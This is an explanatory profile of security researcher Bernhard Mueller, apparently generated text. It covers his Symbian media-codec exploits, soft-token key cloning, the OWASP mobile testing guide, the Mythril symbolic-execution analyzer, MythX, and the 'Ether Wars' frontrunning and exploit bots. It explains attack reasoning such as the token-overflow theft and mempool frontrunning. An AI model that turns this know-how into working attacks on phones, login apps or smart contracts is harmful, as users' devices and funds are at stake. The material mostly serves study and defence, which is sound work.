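# Bernhard Mueller's security career, from mobile apps and Mythril to AI auditing agents

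## Who is Bernhard Mueller, and what did the mobile security work involve?

Bernhard Mueller is a security researcher who finds vulnerabilities, which are flaws that let someone make a program do something its owner did not intend. He first drew attention for breaking into Nokia phones. He later wrote Mythril, a tool that analyzes smart contracts, which are programs stored on a blockchain that can hold and transfer money according to rules in their code. Since 2025 he has built AI agents that look for flaws in code. He publishes under the handles muellerberndt and b-mueller, which help distinguish him from the many other people with his name.

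Mueller studied telecommunications at the Fachhochschule in St. Pölten, Austria. In 2009 he was a consultant at SEC Consult, a security firm in Vienna, and by 2016 he was a director of Vantage Point Security in Singapore. He then joined ConsenSys, which makes software for the Ethereum blockchain, and worked in its Diligence team, which sold audits (systematic reviews of code for vulnerabilities, usually before release). Mythril and MythX, the commercial service that grew out of it, date from those years. According to The Org's *Bernhard Mueller*, a profile in an online business directory, he took a "brief retirement" from Diligence in 2020, then joined two firms that audit smart contracts, Spearbit Labs as a security researcher and Sherlock as AI Research Lead. He was back at work by September 2025, when *Hound* (Mueller, 2025) presented an AI agent for auditing code.

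Before the mobile security work that made his name, Bernhard Mueller found flaws mostly in server software. *User:Bernhard Mueller*, his contributor page at OWASP, a nonprofit that publishes guidance on software security, lists a flaw in the mail program Perdition from 2007, then others in Microsoft SQL Server and IBM Director. Two more followed in 2014, one in Cisco's telephone system and one in ModSecurity, a filter meant to shield websites from attack.

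### Breaking Symbian from a shop-bought phone

Symbian, the operating system on Nokia's smartphones, was then the obvious one to attack. It ran on 46.6 percent of smartphones shipped worldwide in the third quarter of 2008 (O'Reilly's *SymbianOS Security*). Observers still considered it very secure in mid-2009, according to Threatpost's *Researcher Finds Cracks in Symbian Security*, because it let only signed code run with high privileges and no Symbian malware had spread widely.

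Signing keeps strangers' programs off a phone, but it doesn't protect against a flaw in a program that Nokia itself signed and installed if a stranger can send that program data. Media players are an obvious candidate because they have to parse complicated files from any source, and phones of that period accepted videos in ordinary multimedia messages (MMS).

On July 6, 2009, Mueller announced his paper, *From 0 to 0day on Symbian*, on a public mailing list for vulnerability reports. (A "0day" is a vulnerability for which the vendor has no fix yet.) According to the abstract in his post, *Pwning Nokia phones (and other Symbian based smartphones)* (Mueller, 2009), the work started with reverse engineering, which means working out how a program functions from its compiled form, without the source code. Symbian's system programs sit in the phone's read-only memory, where the processor executes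 them in place at fixed addresses. Programs stored this way have lost their import and export tables, which list the functions each component borrows from others and those it offers. Without these tables, an analyst sees jumps to unlabeled addresses. Mueller copied the memory image off the phone, rebuilt the tables and searched the result for calls to unsafe functions, such as those that copy data without checking that it fits.

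Reading code in this way (static analysis) shows where something might go wrong. Finding out what does go wrong requires watching the program run, which was hard to do on the phone. Nokia developers had a debug agent called AppTRK, a small program on the handset that lets a programmer at a connected PC pause an application, inspect its memory and step through its instructions. It was meant for debugging one's own applications and did not work on the system programs in read-only memory. Mueller modified it so that it did. The rest of the work depends on this change, because it made it possible to study those programs on a retail handset. His stated aim was to show that someone could find and exploit bugs even in preinstalled Symbian applications "without having access to special development hardware".

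With the debug agent in place, Mueller could fuzz the phone, that is, feed its software many generated inputs and watch for failures. He built a fuzzer that produced malformed media files for the phone's codecs, the components that decode compressed video and sound, and used the agent to examine what happened when the codecs failed.

Whether a crash can be turned into an exploit (an input or program that makes use of a vulnerability) depends on how the program fails. *Symbian S60 / Nokia firmware media codecs multiple memory corruption vulnerabilities* (Mueller, 2009), an SEC Consult advisory, lists seven libraries with bugs and describes a range of outcomes. In the harmless cases, Symbian detected an illegal operation and shut the program down. In the dangerous ones, the program accessed memory it should not have, in a way an attacker could use to influence function pointers (stored addresses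 that tell a program where to jump next). An attacker who controls those pointers can take over the program counter, the processor register that holds the address of the next instruction, and make the phone run the attacker's code. Mueller warned that attackers could track a phone's position or switch on its microphone, and that worms could spread from handset to handset.

Mueller tested and debugged on one model, an N96. He then sent the resulting files to an E61i and an E71, where they crashed either the message application or the entire operating system, so the bugs were not limited to one model. But these crashes do not show that anyone could take over those two phones. The advisory called all S60 phones with RealPlayer "likely vulnerable" (S60 was Nokia's software platform on top of Symbian). This extrapolates from three devices, but it is reasonable if the phones shared the same libraries.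 SEC Consult withheld the full exploit, which protected Nokia's customers but meant that readers had to take it partly on trust that a controllable crash could be turned into a working attack.

Mueller was also not the first to show that Symbian programs could be exploited. Half a year earlier, Collin Mulliner had given a talk called *Exploiting Symbian* at 25C3, the December 2008 congress of the German hacker association Chaos Computer Club. In the abstract, he promised working exploits for buffer overflows, in which a program writes past the end of the space set aside for some data. Mulliner attributed the earlier lack of such exploits to Symbian's design, which had made it hard to write insecure code until a recent add-on let programmers bring over ordinary C programs. Mueller's bugs were in the media software that Nokia shipped on its phones, so users were exposed without installing anything.

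The advisory puts the discovery in May 2009, but its timeline has SEC Consult sending Nokia the full fuzzing results on June 13, 2008. The second date is almost surely a slip for 2009, because it falls eleven months before the discovery and Nokia did not start selling the N96 until the second half of 2008. OWASP's page does date the paper to 2008, but that page is a list compiled years later. If so, Nokia had a little over three weeks with the crash data, and six days with the paper, before the public release on July 6. That was short notice, which matters for judging Mueller's conduct. There was no patch when the advisory came out, and it gave phone owners only general precautions, such as not opening messages from unknown senders.

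### The Pwnie Award

Mueller's biographies mention a "Best Research" Pwnie Award for mobile work. The Pwnies are annual prizes that security researchers give at the Black Hat conference in Las Vegas for both good work and embarrassing failures. *Pwnie Awards 2009* (Sotirov, 2009), a call for nominations, lists nine categories. None is called "Best Research", and the closest is "Most Innovative Research".

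The Symbian paper won the Pwnie Award for Most Innovative Research in 2009. Sawyer, who wrote down the winners at the ceremony, lists "From 0 to 0day on Symbian" in that category in *Pwnie Awards Bring Fame and Shame*. The list gives no author, but the SEC Consult advisory refers readers to a white paper with nearly the same title for a fuller account of Mueller's findings. A reader's summary on the news site Slashdot, *Linux, Twitter, and Red Hat "Win" Big At Pwnie Awards* (hugmeplz, 2009), also names Mueller among the people honored that week. The biographies are therefore right that he won the prize, although they give its title imprecisely.

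Pwnie Awards' *Pwnie Award Winners 2023* (2023) describes the category as "the most interesting and innovative research", and a tool or even a mailing-list post can qualify. Sawyer adds that people in the industry made the nominations and that several judges who had been nominated themselves stepped aside. The prize reflects how clever knowledgeable peers thought the work was. The judges did not have to assess how many phones were at risk, which Nokia's customers might have wanted to know.

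### Copying a login token

By 2016 banks had begun to replace the small devices that generate login codes with smartphone apps known as soft tokens. That August, Mueller presented research on these apps at the HITB GSEC conference in Singapore, with an accompanying white paper, *Hacking Soft Tokens*.

The most widely used scheme for such codes is the time-based one-time password, which the Internet Engineering Task Force published as a standard in 2011. App and server share a secret key *K*. Both compute

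*T* = ⌊(*t* − *t*₀) / *X*⌋

code = Truncate(HMAC(*K*, *T*)) mod 10^*d*

Here *t* is the current time in seconds, *t*₀ is when the count starts (normally the beginning of 1970), and *X* is the length of a time step, normally 30 seconds, so *T* is the number of whole steps since *t*₀. HMAC is a function that scrambles *K* and *T* so that nobody can work back from the output to the key. Truncate takes 31 bits of the result as a number, and the last *d* digits of that number are the code.

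Anyone with the key and a clock can compute the same code. The standard's test key is the twenty characters 12345678901234567890. At 59 seconds past the start, *T* is 1 and the truncated number is 1,094,287,082. Its last six digits, 287082, are the six-digit code. One second later, *T* becomes 2 and the code changes to 359152.

The formula includes nothing specific to a particular phone, so an attacker who copies *K* can generate valid codes for as long as the bank accepts the key. The server can't tell from the code alone whether it came from the original or the copy. A single stolen code is much less useful because it expires within a minute or so. To copy the key from a hardware token, a thief would have to extract it from a sealed device. A soft token keeps its key on a general-purpose computer that also runs other developers' software, and the app must be able to read the key at every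 login.

Vendors knew this and added defenses to their apps. Obfuscation rewrites a program so that it does the same thing but is much harder to follow. Anti-tampering code checks whether someone has altered the app or is watching it run, and if so, keeps the app from working normally. Many vendors also encrypted the stored key. In his talk *Attacking Software Tokens* (2016), Mueller asked how effectively these measures protect the user's data.

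His answer was that they slow an attacker down. The abstract promises proof-of-concept exploits against current products of major vendors, by methods that run from ordinary code reading up to customized operating-system kernels and emulation of a whole phone. One can see in principle why the heavier methods work. An app's self-checks can only examine the surroundings that the operating system presents to it, and an attacker who controls the operating system decides what the app sees. Encrypting the key runs into a related difficulty, since whatever the app needs for decryption must be within the app's reach too, and then it is within reach of someone who has taken the app apart. (A PIN that the app never stores is an exception, as long as the attacker cannot guess it or watch the user type it.)

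Cloning is still difficult. *Hacking mobile login tokens tricky but doable, says reverse-engineer*, a news item on the organizers' site (l33tdawg, 2016), reports Mueller's view that the effort of building a cloning tool depends on the quality of the app's defenses, and that for the widely used products it would take a skilled and resourceful attacker. He was describing what such an attacker could do, and the item mentions no thefts. But an attacker has to do the hard part, understanding the app, only once per version, and malware can then repeatedly copy keys from infected phones. Obfuscation is therefore worthwhile to the extent that vendors change it faster than attackers get through it. Mueller seems to have had a similar view, since his talk also offered ways to assess how effective a given set of obfuscations is.

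### A manual for everyone else

Work like this depended on the individual tester's skill, so a bank that hired two testers could get two quite different examinations of the same app. OWASP already had a testing guide for web applications, but phone apps raise problems that websites do not, because they keep data on devices that may be lost or infected, and anyone can download them and take them apart. Milan Singh Thakur started a mobile guide in 2015 as a shared document on Google Drive. According to OWASP's page, Mueller joined as a volunteer project leader and author in early 2016. In October of that year, the project moved to GitHub, where contributors could propose and review changes as they would with code.

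The team put together an early, experimental edition of the *Mobile Security Testing Guide* (Mueller and Schleier, 2017) at an OWASP summit in London. According to its introduction, the content is not final, and an editing conflict in the acknowledgments left the list of authors printed twice, with one surname spelled two ways. Mueller's fellow author was Sven Schleier, a penetration tester (someone companies pay to attack their systems). Romuald Szkudlarek and Jeroen Willemsen were co-authors, a rank that required at least 2,000 additions to the text. Neither of the earlier Google drafts credits Mueller, so his work belongs to the later phase of the project. The guide credits people by how much they added, not by what they wrote, so it is harder to tell which chapters were his.

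According to his profile on The Org, Mueller also helped create the guide's companion, the Mobile Application Security Verification Standard (MASVS). The standard lists requirements for a secure app, and the guide explains how to check whether an app meets them, usually by examining its code and by running it.

One requirement in the standard's section on data storage is that an app must not write sensitive data to the application logs. Programmers log data while debugging and then forget to remove the logging code. If an app records the user's session token at every login, for example, anyone who gets hold of the log can act as that user. In the static half of the test, the tester searches the code for calls to the system's logging functions and checks what each one writes. In the dynamic half, the tester uses every feature of the app with recognizable data, such as a made-up password, and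 watches for it in the device's log. Each half can catch leaks that the other misses, because a code search can miss a logging call inside a third-party library, and a test run covers only the screens that the tester visits. If the password turns up in the log, the app fails, and another tester who follows the same steps should get the same result.

The first version of the standard also fits with Mueller's soft-token work, in which he had just spent months getting past obfuscation and anti-tampering. It puts these protections in a category of their own, separate from the ordinary security levels, on the grounds that an app is not vulnerable merely because it lacks them. They make reverse engineering harder but cannot make up for a missing control elsewhere.

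The guide also teaches testers to do the reverse engineering themselves. Its Android chapter, *Android Reverse Engineering Guide*, begins by describing Android as a favorable platform because its source code is public, so testers can study it and build a modified version, and because even retail phones have a developer mode. By contrast, Mueller had to crack the debugger on Symbian in 2009 before he could begin.

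Mueller had moved on to Ethereum by the time the guide matured. Schleier became its leader alongside Carlos Holguera, whom the 2017 edition lists among its minor contributors. In 2022, OWASP renamed it the Mobile Application Security Testing Guide (MASTG). The second version of the standard, released in 2023, reduced the requirements to a short list of general controls and left the details to the guide's tests.

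## How does Mythril find a flaw in a smart contract?

Ethereum contracts are much easier to obtain than the Nokia programs Mueller had to copy off a phone in 2009. Ethereum, like Bitcoin, is a public ledger, so anyone can download a contract and examine it without the owner's permission.

An account on the ledger has an address and a balance in ether, Ethereum's currency. A contract is an account that also has code and storage, a table of 256-bit numbers that persists between uses. To use a contract, someone sends it a transaction, which carries input data and sometimes ether. The computers in the network then run the code on the Ethereum Virtual Machine (EVM), a simulated processor with exact rules, so they all compute the same new balances and storage. The EVM runs bytecode, a compact series of numeric instructions. Programmers usually write contracts in the language Solidity and compile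 them to bytecode. Many never publish the Solidity code, so outsiders often have only the bytecode to work from.

A flaw in a contract can cost its users money at once, because the contract holds the money. In July 2017 a thief took 153,037 ether, worth more than $30 million, from wallet contracts made by the company Parity, using only transactions that the wallets' code accepted. Flaws are also hard to repair, because the EVM's rules don't let developers change a contract's code after deploying it. Developers can prepare for repairs by having one contract forward its calls to a second contract that they can replace, but this makes the system harder to reason about. The thief got in through the way Parity's wallets forwarded their calls to a shared library.

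Analysis is easier because the EVM has only about 140 instructions and lacks the files, network connections and parallel threads that are hard to model in ordinary software.

### A disassembler first

Mueller appears to have created Mythril in the second half of 2017, although his profile on an audit-contest site, Cantina's *muellerberndt*, gives the date as "early 2017". ConsenSys Diligence's *Mythril*, the release data from PyPI (the main public collection of Python packages), lists the first upload on September 19, 2017. In his announcement on HackerNoon, Mueller wrote that he had started looking into Ethereum "a few weeks ago". He already discussed the Parity theft there, so those weeks can't have been in early 2017.

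The first version also did much less than the profile suggests. Its PyPI description, *Mythril*, presents an assembler and disassembler for testing implementations of the EVM. (A disassembler turns bytecode back into readable instructions.) By the time of the announcement, Mythril could also copy contracts from the ledger into a database and search them for particular functions or instruction sequences. Mueller wanted to find other contracts with flaws like Parity's. He had found good tools for looking at one contract at a time, but none that let him search the whole blockchain efficiently or script an analysis in Python. An early manual, PyPI's *A reversing and bug hunting framework for the Ethereum blockchain*, describes the tool as a spare-time project and includes a request that users "do the right thing" with what they find.

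Mythril gained symbolic execution, the method that made it known, after that first release. Symbolic execution runs a program on unknowns instead of concrete values to learn which inputs lead to which outcomes. Mueller was not the first to try it on contracts. *Symbolic execution*, an overview on a forum for contract developers, names the tool Oyente as one of the first published approaches.

### From bytecode to a triggering transaction

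Mueller (2018), in *Smashing Ethereum Smart Contracts for Fun and Real Profit*, describes how Mythril works. The analysis goes like this:

1. Mythril loads the bytecode, either by compiling a Solidity file or by downloading a deployed contract.
2. It runs the code in LASER, Mueller's own version of the EVM, with symbols in place of the input data, the sender and the amount of ether sent. If the code multiplies an unknown input *x* by 4, LASER stores the expression 4*x*.
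3. At a conditional jump, a concrete run goes one way. If the condition depends on an unknown, LASER forks and follows both.
4. Each branch adds its condition to a list. All the conditions along a path, joined by "and", make up the path formula, which an input must satisfy for execution to go that way.
5. Detection modules check the states along each path for something dangerous, such as an instruction that sends ether to a stranger.
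6. Mythril gives the path formula to Z3, an SMT solver from Microsoft Research. An SMT solver finds values that satisfy a set of logical and arithmetic constraints, or shows that none exist. If Z3 finds values, they are the contents of a transaction that triggers the flaw.

The solver's negative answers are useful too. The paper has a small contract with two functions, each of which ends in an assertion, a condition that the programmer believes will always hold. The first function asserts that 4*x* < 1024. The path on which this fails has the formula

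4*x* ≥ 1024

and Mythril returned *x* = 512. The second function rejects any *x* above 256 and then asserts that 4*x* ≤ 1024. For that assertion to fail, an input would have to satisfy

*x* ≤ 256 and 4*x* > 1024

which no number does. This settles the matter for all 2²⁵⁶ possible inputs (about 10⁷⁷), far more than anyone could test one by one.

### How to kill the cat

In 2019 Mueller gave a talk at IT-SECX, a security conference at his old college in St. Pölten. The slides, ConsenSys Diligence's *Smashing Smart Contracts* (2019), work through the question "How to kill the cat?" using a contract that takes one input, called grantSurvival, and then either stops normally or destroys itself. It destroys itself with the EVM instruction SELFDESTRUCT, which at the time deleted a contract and sent its remaining ether to a chosen address. Since an Ethereum upgrade in 2024, the instruction usually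 only sends the ether.

The contract applies the instruction ISZERO to the input twice. ISZERO replaces 0 with 1 and any other number with 0, so compilers apply it twice to turn any nonzero value into exactly 1. The conditional jump, JUMPI, then tests the result. With a concrete input of 1, the value goes from 1 to 0 and back to 1, so the contract jumps to STOP and the cat lives.

With an unknown input *x*, LASER can't tell which way the jump goes, so it follows both branches and records a condition for each:

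STOP: ISZERO(ISZERO(*x*)) = 1

SELFDESTRUCT: ISZERO(ISZERO(*x*)) = 0

The second condition can be solved from the outside in. The outer ISZERO returns 0 only if it receives a nonzero value. That value comes from the inner ISZERO, which always returns 0 or 1, so it must be 1. The inner ISZERO returns 1 only if *x* = 0, so 0 is the only input that reaches SELFDESTRUCT. Mueller's slide instead substitutes 0 into the survival condition and shows that the condition is false.

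A fuzzer would find this one quickly, because 0 is among the first values it would try. The advantage of a solver is clearer in a hacking contest puzzle that Mueller includes in the 2018 paper. The contract pays out and destroys itself if the caller supplies the right 23-character string, but it scrambles the string in a loop of 23 rounds before comparing it with a stored value. There are too many possible strings to guess, and a person would normally have to work out the scrambling and reverse it. Mythril followed the loop symbolically to the self-destruct instruction, and Z3 returned the string THC{wow_such_EVM_skill}.

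### A theft in two steps

Because storage persists between transactions, one transaction can change a contract's state so that a later one can exploit it. To find such flaws, an analyzer has to start a second symbolic run from every state in which the first transaction can leave the contract. The version of Mythril in the 2018 paper could not yet do this, but by November of that year Mythril could. In *Practical Smart Contract Security Analysis and Exploitation*, Mueller (2018) demonstrated it on TokenSale, a practice contract that buys and sells tokens for one ether each.

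The module for this case, Ether Thief, looks for a state in which someone other than the contract's creator can withdraw more ether than they ever paid in. The profit requirement keeps it from reporting every contract that gives refunds. On a new TokenSale contract, a stranger has no tokens to sell, so no single transaction meets the conditions.

TokenSale's buy function checks that the ether sent equals the number of tokens times the price. The EVM counts ether in units of 10⁻¹⁸, so the price is 10¹⁸, and it keeps only the last 256 bits of any product. Let *n* be the number of tokens bought and *m* the number sold. A thief who pays nothing needs

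buy: *n* · 10¹⁸ mod 2²⁵⁶ = 0

sell: *m* ≤ *n* and *m* · 10¹⁸ mod 2²⁵⁶ > 0

The sell conditions are easy to meet if *n* is large, so the hard part is satisfying the first line. Since 10¹⁸ = 2¹⁸ · 5¹⁸, any multiple of 2²³⁸ works as *n*, because the product is then a multiple of 2²⁵⁶, which the EVM records as 0. Mythril found *n* = 2²⁵³. The first transaction buys that many tokens for nothing, and the second sells some of them for ether.

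Mythril's second transaction would not have worked as printed. It had left the contract's balance as an unknown and so proposed selling an absurdly large number of tokens. Mueller notes that an attacker would lower the figure to match what the contract holds. (Newer versions of Solidity stop a transaction when a product overflows like this, unless the programmer turns the check off.)

### What a clean report leaves open

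Twenty independent conditional jumps in a row allow more than a million paths (2²⁰), and loops add more with every iteration. If one transaction can leave a contract in *k* different states, a sequence of *t* transactions can lead to as many as *k*ᵗ states.

Mueller's 2019 slides give run times for 63 sample contracts. The last column is for a version that skips a path in later transactions unless the path is new, reads something the previous transaction changed, or writes something that is read elsewhere.

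| Transactions | Full search | With skipping |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 297 s | n/a |
| 2 | 2,346 s | 1,152 s |
| 3 | 9,943 s | 2,242 s |
| 4 | too long | 7,440 s |

With skipping, analyzing three transactions takes about as long as analyzing two did before, but the time still grows quickly with each added transaction. Any practical run therefore has to stop at some number of transactions, and longer sequences go unexamined. In the November 2018 article, Mueller demonstrates this with a contract that anyone can destroy in three steps: give a password, claim ownership, then call the kill function. At the default limit of two transactions, Mythril reported that the analysis had finished successfully and found no issues. When the limit was raised to three, it found both the flaw and the password, "cryptokitty".

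The default number of transactions is still two in the Mythril source code that accompanies its online manual. The code also limits the depth of a path to 128, calls from one contract into another to three levels, and loops to three rounds. That loop limit would presumably have cut off the 23-round puzzle. The time limit is ten seconds for each solver query from a detection module and a day for the whole run. The manual is less reliable on these defaults. Its *Security Analysis* page gives the depth as 22, and one of its tutorials gives the number of transactions as three.

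These limits can hide large parts of a contract. In the GitHub discussion *How to make Mythril analyze all functions to their regular end at RETURN/STOP?*, a user wanted a list of every function in the ShieldController contract that Mythril had run to completion. The first attempt listed only the constructor (the code that runs once, at deployment) and a function that did not belong to ShieldController. After a fix, eleven of the contract's functions were still missing, including those for transferring ownership and claiming tokens. A maintainer explained that some functions cannot finish until earlier transactions have set the right values in storage. The remedies were to allow more transactions, which is slow, or to treat storage as unknown too. Treating storage as unknown lets Mythril explore more paths, but some of them start from states the contract could never reach, so some of the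 flaws it finds will not be real.

A clean report occasionally means Mythril analyzed nothing. A guide from the audit firm MixBytes shows a log with a warning that Mythril had failed to create the contract. The next line is a message that the analysis completed successfully and detected no issues.

More computing time would not help with flaws that no module looks for. According to Mythril's documentation, the tool cannot find mistakes in business logic, where code breaks no general rule but does something its author did not intend. If a lending contract charges the wrong interest rate, for example, nothing in the bytecode marks the rate as wrong. The documentation also calls the analysis "generally unsound", meaning that it can miss flaws of the kind it searches for. A clean report therefore means that Mythril's modules found nothing on the paths it explored, and the developer still has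 to find out which paths those were. When Z3 shows that a path formula has no solution, that is a proof, but it covers only that path.

### The paper and the "actual" profit

Mueller presented the work at the Hack in the Box conference in Amsterdam on April 12, 2018. The session page calls it *Smashing Ethereum Smart Contracts for Fun and ACTUAL Profit* (Mueller, 2018), while the paper's title has "Real Profit". Both titles allude to "Smashing the Stack for Fun and Profit", a 1996 article in the hacker magazine Phrack, published under the name Aleph One, that taught a generation of readers how to exploit buffer overflows. Mueller read it in his first year at university and credits it with turning him from web design to security. The joke in the new title is that the profit in those days was mostly other researchers' respect, whereas a flaw in a contract can be worth money.

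Mueller mainly argues in the paper that symbolic execution, which is usually too slow and too hard to apply to large programs, suits Ethereum because the EVM is so simple. He writes that it is possible "to achieve 100% path coverage with typical smart contracts", which was optimistic. Full coverage may be possible for a single call to a small contract, but the 2019 run times show that it quickly becomes infeasible when calls build on each other.

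Mueller demonstrated Mythril on a contract he wrote with a hidden flaw, modeled on an entry in a contest for deceptive code. The contract's owner can withdraw all the ether, while its manager can only edit a list of bonus codes. The owner's address is in storage slot 0, and no function appears to change it. Mueller had Mythril search for any instruction that could write to that slot.

It found one in the function that edits the bonus codes. Solidity stores element *i* of the list at slot *h* + *i*, where *h* is a fixed number computed with a hash function, and the sum wraps around at 2²⁵⁶. Element 2²⁵⁶ − *h* is therefore stored at slot 0. A length check should rule out such an index, but the function that removes a code also works on an empty list, which wraps the list's length around to 2²⁵⁶ − 1. The manager can call the removal function once, then edit element 2²⁵⁶ − *h* to name a new owner.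 A person reading the Solidity code could easily miss this, because the code doesn't show the storage layout.

The same search gave warnings that Mueller had to dismiss. One required an input with a hash of 0, which nobody could hope to find, and another required trillions of entries in the list. He therefore tells readers to check Mythril's results by hand.

The rest of the paper applies Mythril to well-known disasters. In November 2017 a user called devops199 took ownership of Parity's wallet library, which nobody had initialized, and then destroyed it with a second transaction, apparently by accident. This permanently froze the money in every wallet that relied on the library, with estimates ranging from $150 million to $300 million. Mythril could not yet chain transactions, so it identified the stored value that guarded the self-destruct instruction, searched for any function that could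 overwrite it, and found the one that sets the owners. This shortcut would also flag a wallet that its owners had already initialized, where the attack fails.

Mueller used a similar check on Rubixi, a pyramid scheme whose author had copied the code from another contract and forgotten to rename the constructor. Under Solidity's rules at the time, this turned the constructor into an ordinary function, and anyone who called it became the owner and could collect the fees. Once Mythril could follow calls from one contract into another, the check also flagged the wallets robbed in July 2017 (the paper misdates that theft to November).

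The DAO, an investment fund run by a contract, lost 3.6 million ether in 2016 because it paid people before reducing their balances. The attacker's contract received each payment and immediately requested another. Mythril looks for this pattern by flagging changes to storage that come after a call to an outside address. It flagged eight such changes in the DAO's code, although Mueller says he had not had time to examine them in detail.

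All of these incidents were famous by 2018, and Mueller built the checks knowing what had gone wrong. These examples are good evidence that the method can express such flaws and find them in real bytecode, but they are weak evidence of how well Mythril would do on contracts nobody had studied yet. Mueller called the paper "not groundbreaking by any measure".

The paper was better received at the Pwnie Awards, where it was nominated but did not win. Pwnie Awards' *The 2018 Pwnie Nominee For Most Innovative Research* (2018) credits "Bernhard Muller" with an approach for modeling Ethereum contracts for symbolic analysis. Its reasoning is close to the paper's own argument that complexity often makes such analysis impractical, but the EVM is simple enough for it to work on real programs. A later speaker biography counts two nominations, for mobile and blockchain work, and one win, which was for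 the Symbian paper nine years before the 2018 nomination.

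## What became of Mythril at ConsenSys, and how well did it work?

Soon after he released Mythril, Mueller joined ConsenSys Diligence as a smart contract auditor and software engineer, according to his Cantina profile. Ethos.dev's *Introducing ConsenSys Diligence* recounts that ConsenSys introduced the team in 2017, when startups felt "immense pressure" to write and deploy contracts quickly so they could sell tokens. The team's auditors reviewed code by hand for projects such as the exchanges 0x and Uniswap. ConsenSys' *Blockchain Security & Ethereum Smart Contract Audits* describes audits in which the auditors first agreed with the client on which security properties to test, then ran several analysis tools, went through the code themselves and wrote a report with suggested fixes.

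Mueller also represented the commercial service MythX in public. CypherHunter, a directory of people in the cryptocurrency business, lists him as MythX's "Chief Hacking Officer". He presented the service on The Bitcoin Podcast and wrote articles for the MythX blog.

In one of those articles, ConsenSys Diligence's *MythX Tech* (2019), he explained why Mythril needed a successor. Users had downloaded it 470,000 times, but he had not expected it to be very useful to developers, and he wrote that "Mythril sucks for developers". It took a long time to install, had more than 30 command-line options, used a lot of computing power and tended to break on large projects.

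### Three analyzers behind one interface

In early 2018, Mueller wanted developers to be able to send a contract to an online service and get back a report. ConsenSys paid for two developers at first, and by the end of 2019 the team had 18 members. They called the service Mythril Platform until they received legal threats, which Mueller blamed on the "Tolkien troll army" (mithril is a metal in Tolkien's novels).

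MythX ran three analyzers on each contract:

- Maru, which Gerhard Wagner started, read the source code without running it. This is fast and can cover code that the other two never reach. But a suspicious line is harmless if no attacker can get to it, and Maru could not reliably tell, so its results were the least dependable.
- Harvey was a fuzzer. It ran the contract on concrete inputs, recorded the path each one took and used this to choose new inputs. A failure in such a run has actually happened, and a fuzzer can try long series of transactions without following every branch. It has trouble with narrow conditions, such as a check for one particular 256-bit number.
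- Mythril could solve for such a number, but it slowed down sharply with each added transaction.

*Harvey* (Wüstholz and Christakis, 2019) reduces the fuzzer's weakness by predicting from earlier runs which inputs are likely to reach new code. It also generates sequences of transactions, such as bids from several users in an auction. On 27 real contracts, these techniques helped Harvey cover more code and find more flaws, in most cases orders of magnitude faster.

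The analyzers could also use each other's results. Maru could flag arithmetic to check more closely, or paths that the others could skip. *Targeted Greybox Fuzzing with Static Lookahead Analysis* (2019) tested a similar idea, using a static analyzer called Bran to steer Harvey toward hard-to-reach places in the code. This beat ordinary fuzzing for 83 percent of the targets, with a median speed-up of up to 14 times. In MythX, a last stage rechecked the findings, removed duplicates and made the results readable for developers.

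According to ConsenSys' *FAQ*, a scan took 5, 30 or 90 minutes, depending on the customer's plan. On the same page, ConsenSys advises customers to get a human audit as well, because MythX, like Mythril, could not detect flaws in business logic by itself. As a partial remedy, MythX let developers write their own rules into a contract as assertions, and Harvey and Mythril would then look for ways to break them.

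In November 2019 MythX separated from Diligence and became its partner, as ConsenSys Diligence's *Stepping into the light* (2019) announced. ConsenSys shut the service down on March 31, 2026, according to two developers, Kim in *MythX Shutdown* and tHelloWorld in *Life after MythX*. Both were promoting replacements. Kim also describes MythX as partly built on Slither, a free static analyzer from Trail of Bits, which doesn't match Mueller's account of Maru. But tHelloWorld had used MythX, and learned of the shutdown when a script that called it stopped working.

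Mythril outlived MythX. Its code is still free under the MIT license, as the team promised in Kauri's *MythX is Upping the Smart Contract Security Game* (2019), and ConsenSys Diligence still owns the repository. Other developers took over much of the work while Mueller was still at ConsenSys. In 2019 he credited Joran Honig, Nikhil Parasaram and Nathan Peercy with rebuilding the symbolic execution engine.

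Mythril has seen little development lately. Its newest release, 0.24.8, dates from March 2024. The repository last changed on November 3, 2025 and had 121 open issues, according to *ConsenSysDiligence/mythril*, its entry in the open-source project directory Good First Issue. In November 2026, Mythril's PyPI page still recommended MythX to developers. Diligence may have left ConsenSys. *Securing Ethereum*, a copy of the team's website at an unofficial address, calls the auditors "Consensys Alumni" and offers audits in which they direct AI agents.

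### The Ether Wars

Mythril's output includes the transactions that trigger a flaw, so writing a program that uses them to steal takes little more work. On August 11, 2019, at the hacker conference DEF CON in Las Vegas, Mueller and Daniel Luca, a security engineer at Diligence, presented *The Ether Wars* (2019), which showed what happens when several people write such programs.

They presented three bots. Karl watches the blockchain for new contracts, checks them for flaws and tests the resulting exploits in a sandbox, away from the real chain. Scrooge McEtherface, Mueller's bot, turns Mythril's findings into ready-to-run attacks of up to three transactions. Theo waits for someone else to attempt an attack and launches its own attack first.

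Theo can do this because a transaction does not take effect immediately. It waits in a public pool until someone adds it to the next block of the ledger. In 2019 that was the job of miners, who were paid a fee for each transaction:

fee = gas used × gas price

Gas measures how much computation a transaction needs, and the sender chooses the gas price. ConsenSys Diligence's slides for the talk, *The Ether Wars* (2019), explain that miners sorted transactions by gas price, highest first.

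Suppose a bot finds that anyone can withdraw 10 ether from a contract, and sends the withdrawal at a gas price of 20. Theo detects the transaction in the pool and sends a copy with its own address as the recipient and a gas price of 21. The miner runs Theo's transaction first, so Theo gets the 10 ether. By the time the first bot's transaction runs, the contract is empty, and that bot still has to pay its fee.

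Copying fails if the attack works only from the sender's own account, if a miner includes the transaction without it entering the pool, or if the attacker goes through their own contract. Scrooge wrapped its attack in such a contract to hide the transactions from frontrunning bots (bots like Theo that jump the queue). The contract could also cancel all the transactions if the attack failed.

Would-be thieves also had to worry about honeypots, contracts that look vulnerable but keep the money of anyone who tries to rob them. *The Art of The Scam* (Torres, Steichen and State, 2019) describes eight kinds. One example, MultiplicatorX3, has a function that appears to return the caller's payment along with the contract's whole balance, if the payment is at least as large as that balance. If the contract holds 1 ether, it looks as if anyone can send 1 and get 2 back.

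The catch is that the EVM adds the incoming ether to the balance before it runs the code. If the contract held *b* and the victim sends *v*, the condition for a payout is therefore

*v* ≥ *b* + *v*

which is true only if *b* = 0, when there is nothing to win. The victim's ether stays in the contract until the person who set the trap collects it.

This trap works on people who read the Solidity code too quickly. It should not work on a bot that models the EVM correctly, because a solver would find no solution with *b* above zero. A subtler trap could catch a bot, for example by changing the contract after the bot has tested its attack but before the real attack runs. The order of transactions would then determine whether the bot takes the contract's money or loses its own. Mueller and Luca's talk also covered ways to cheat the traps themselves.

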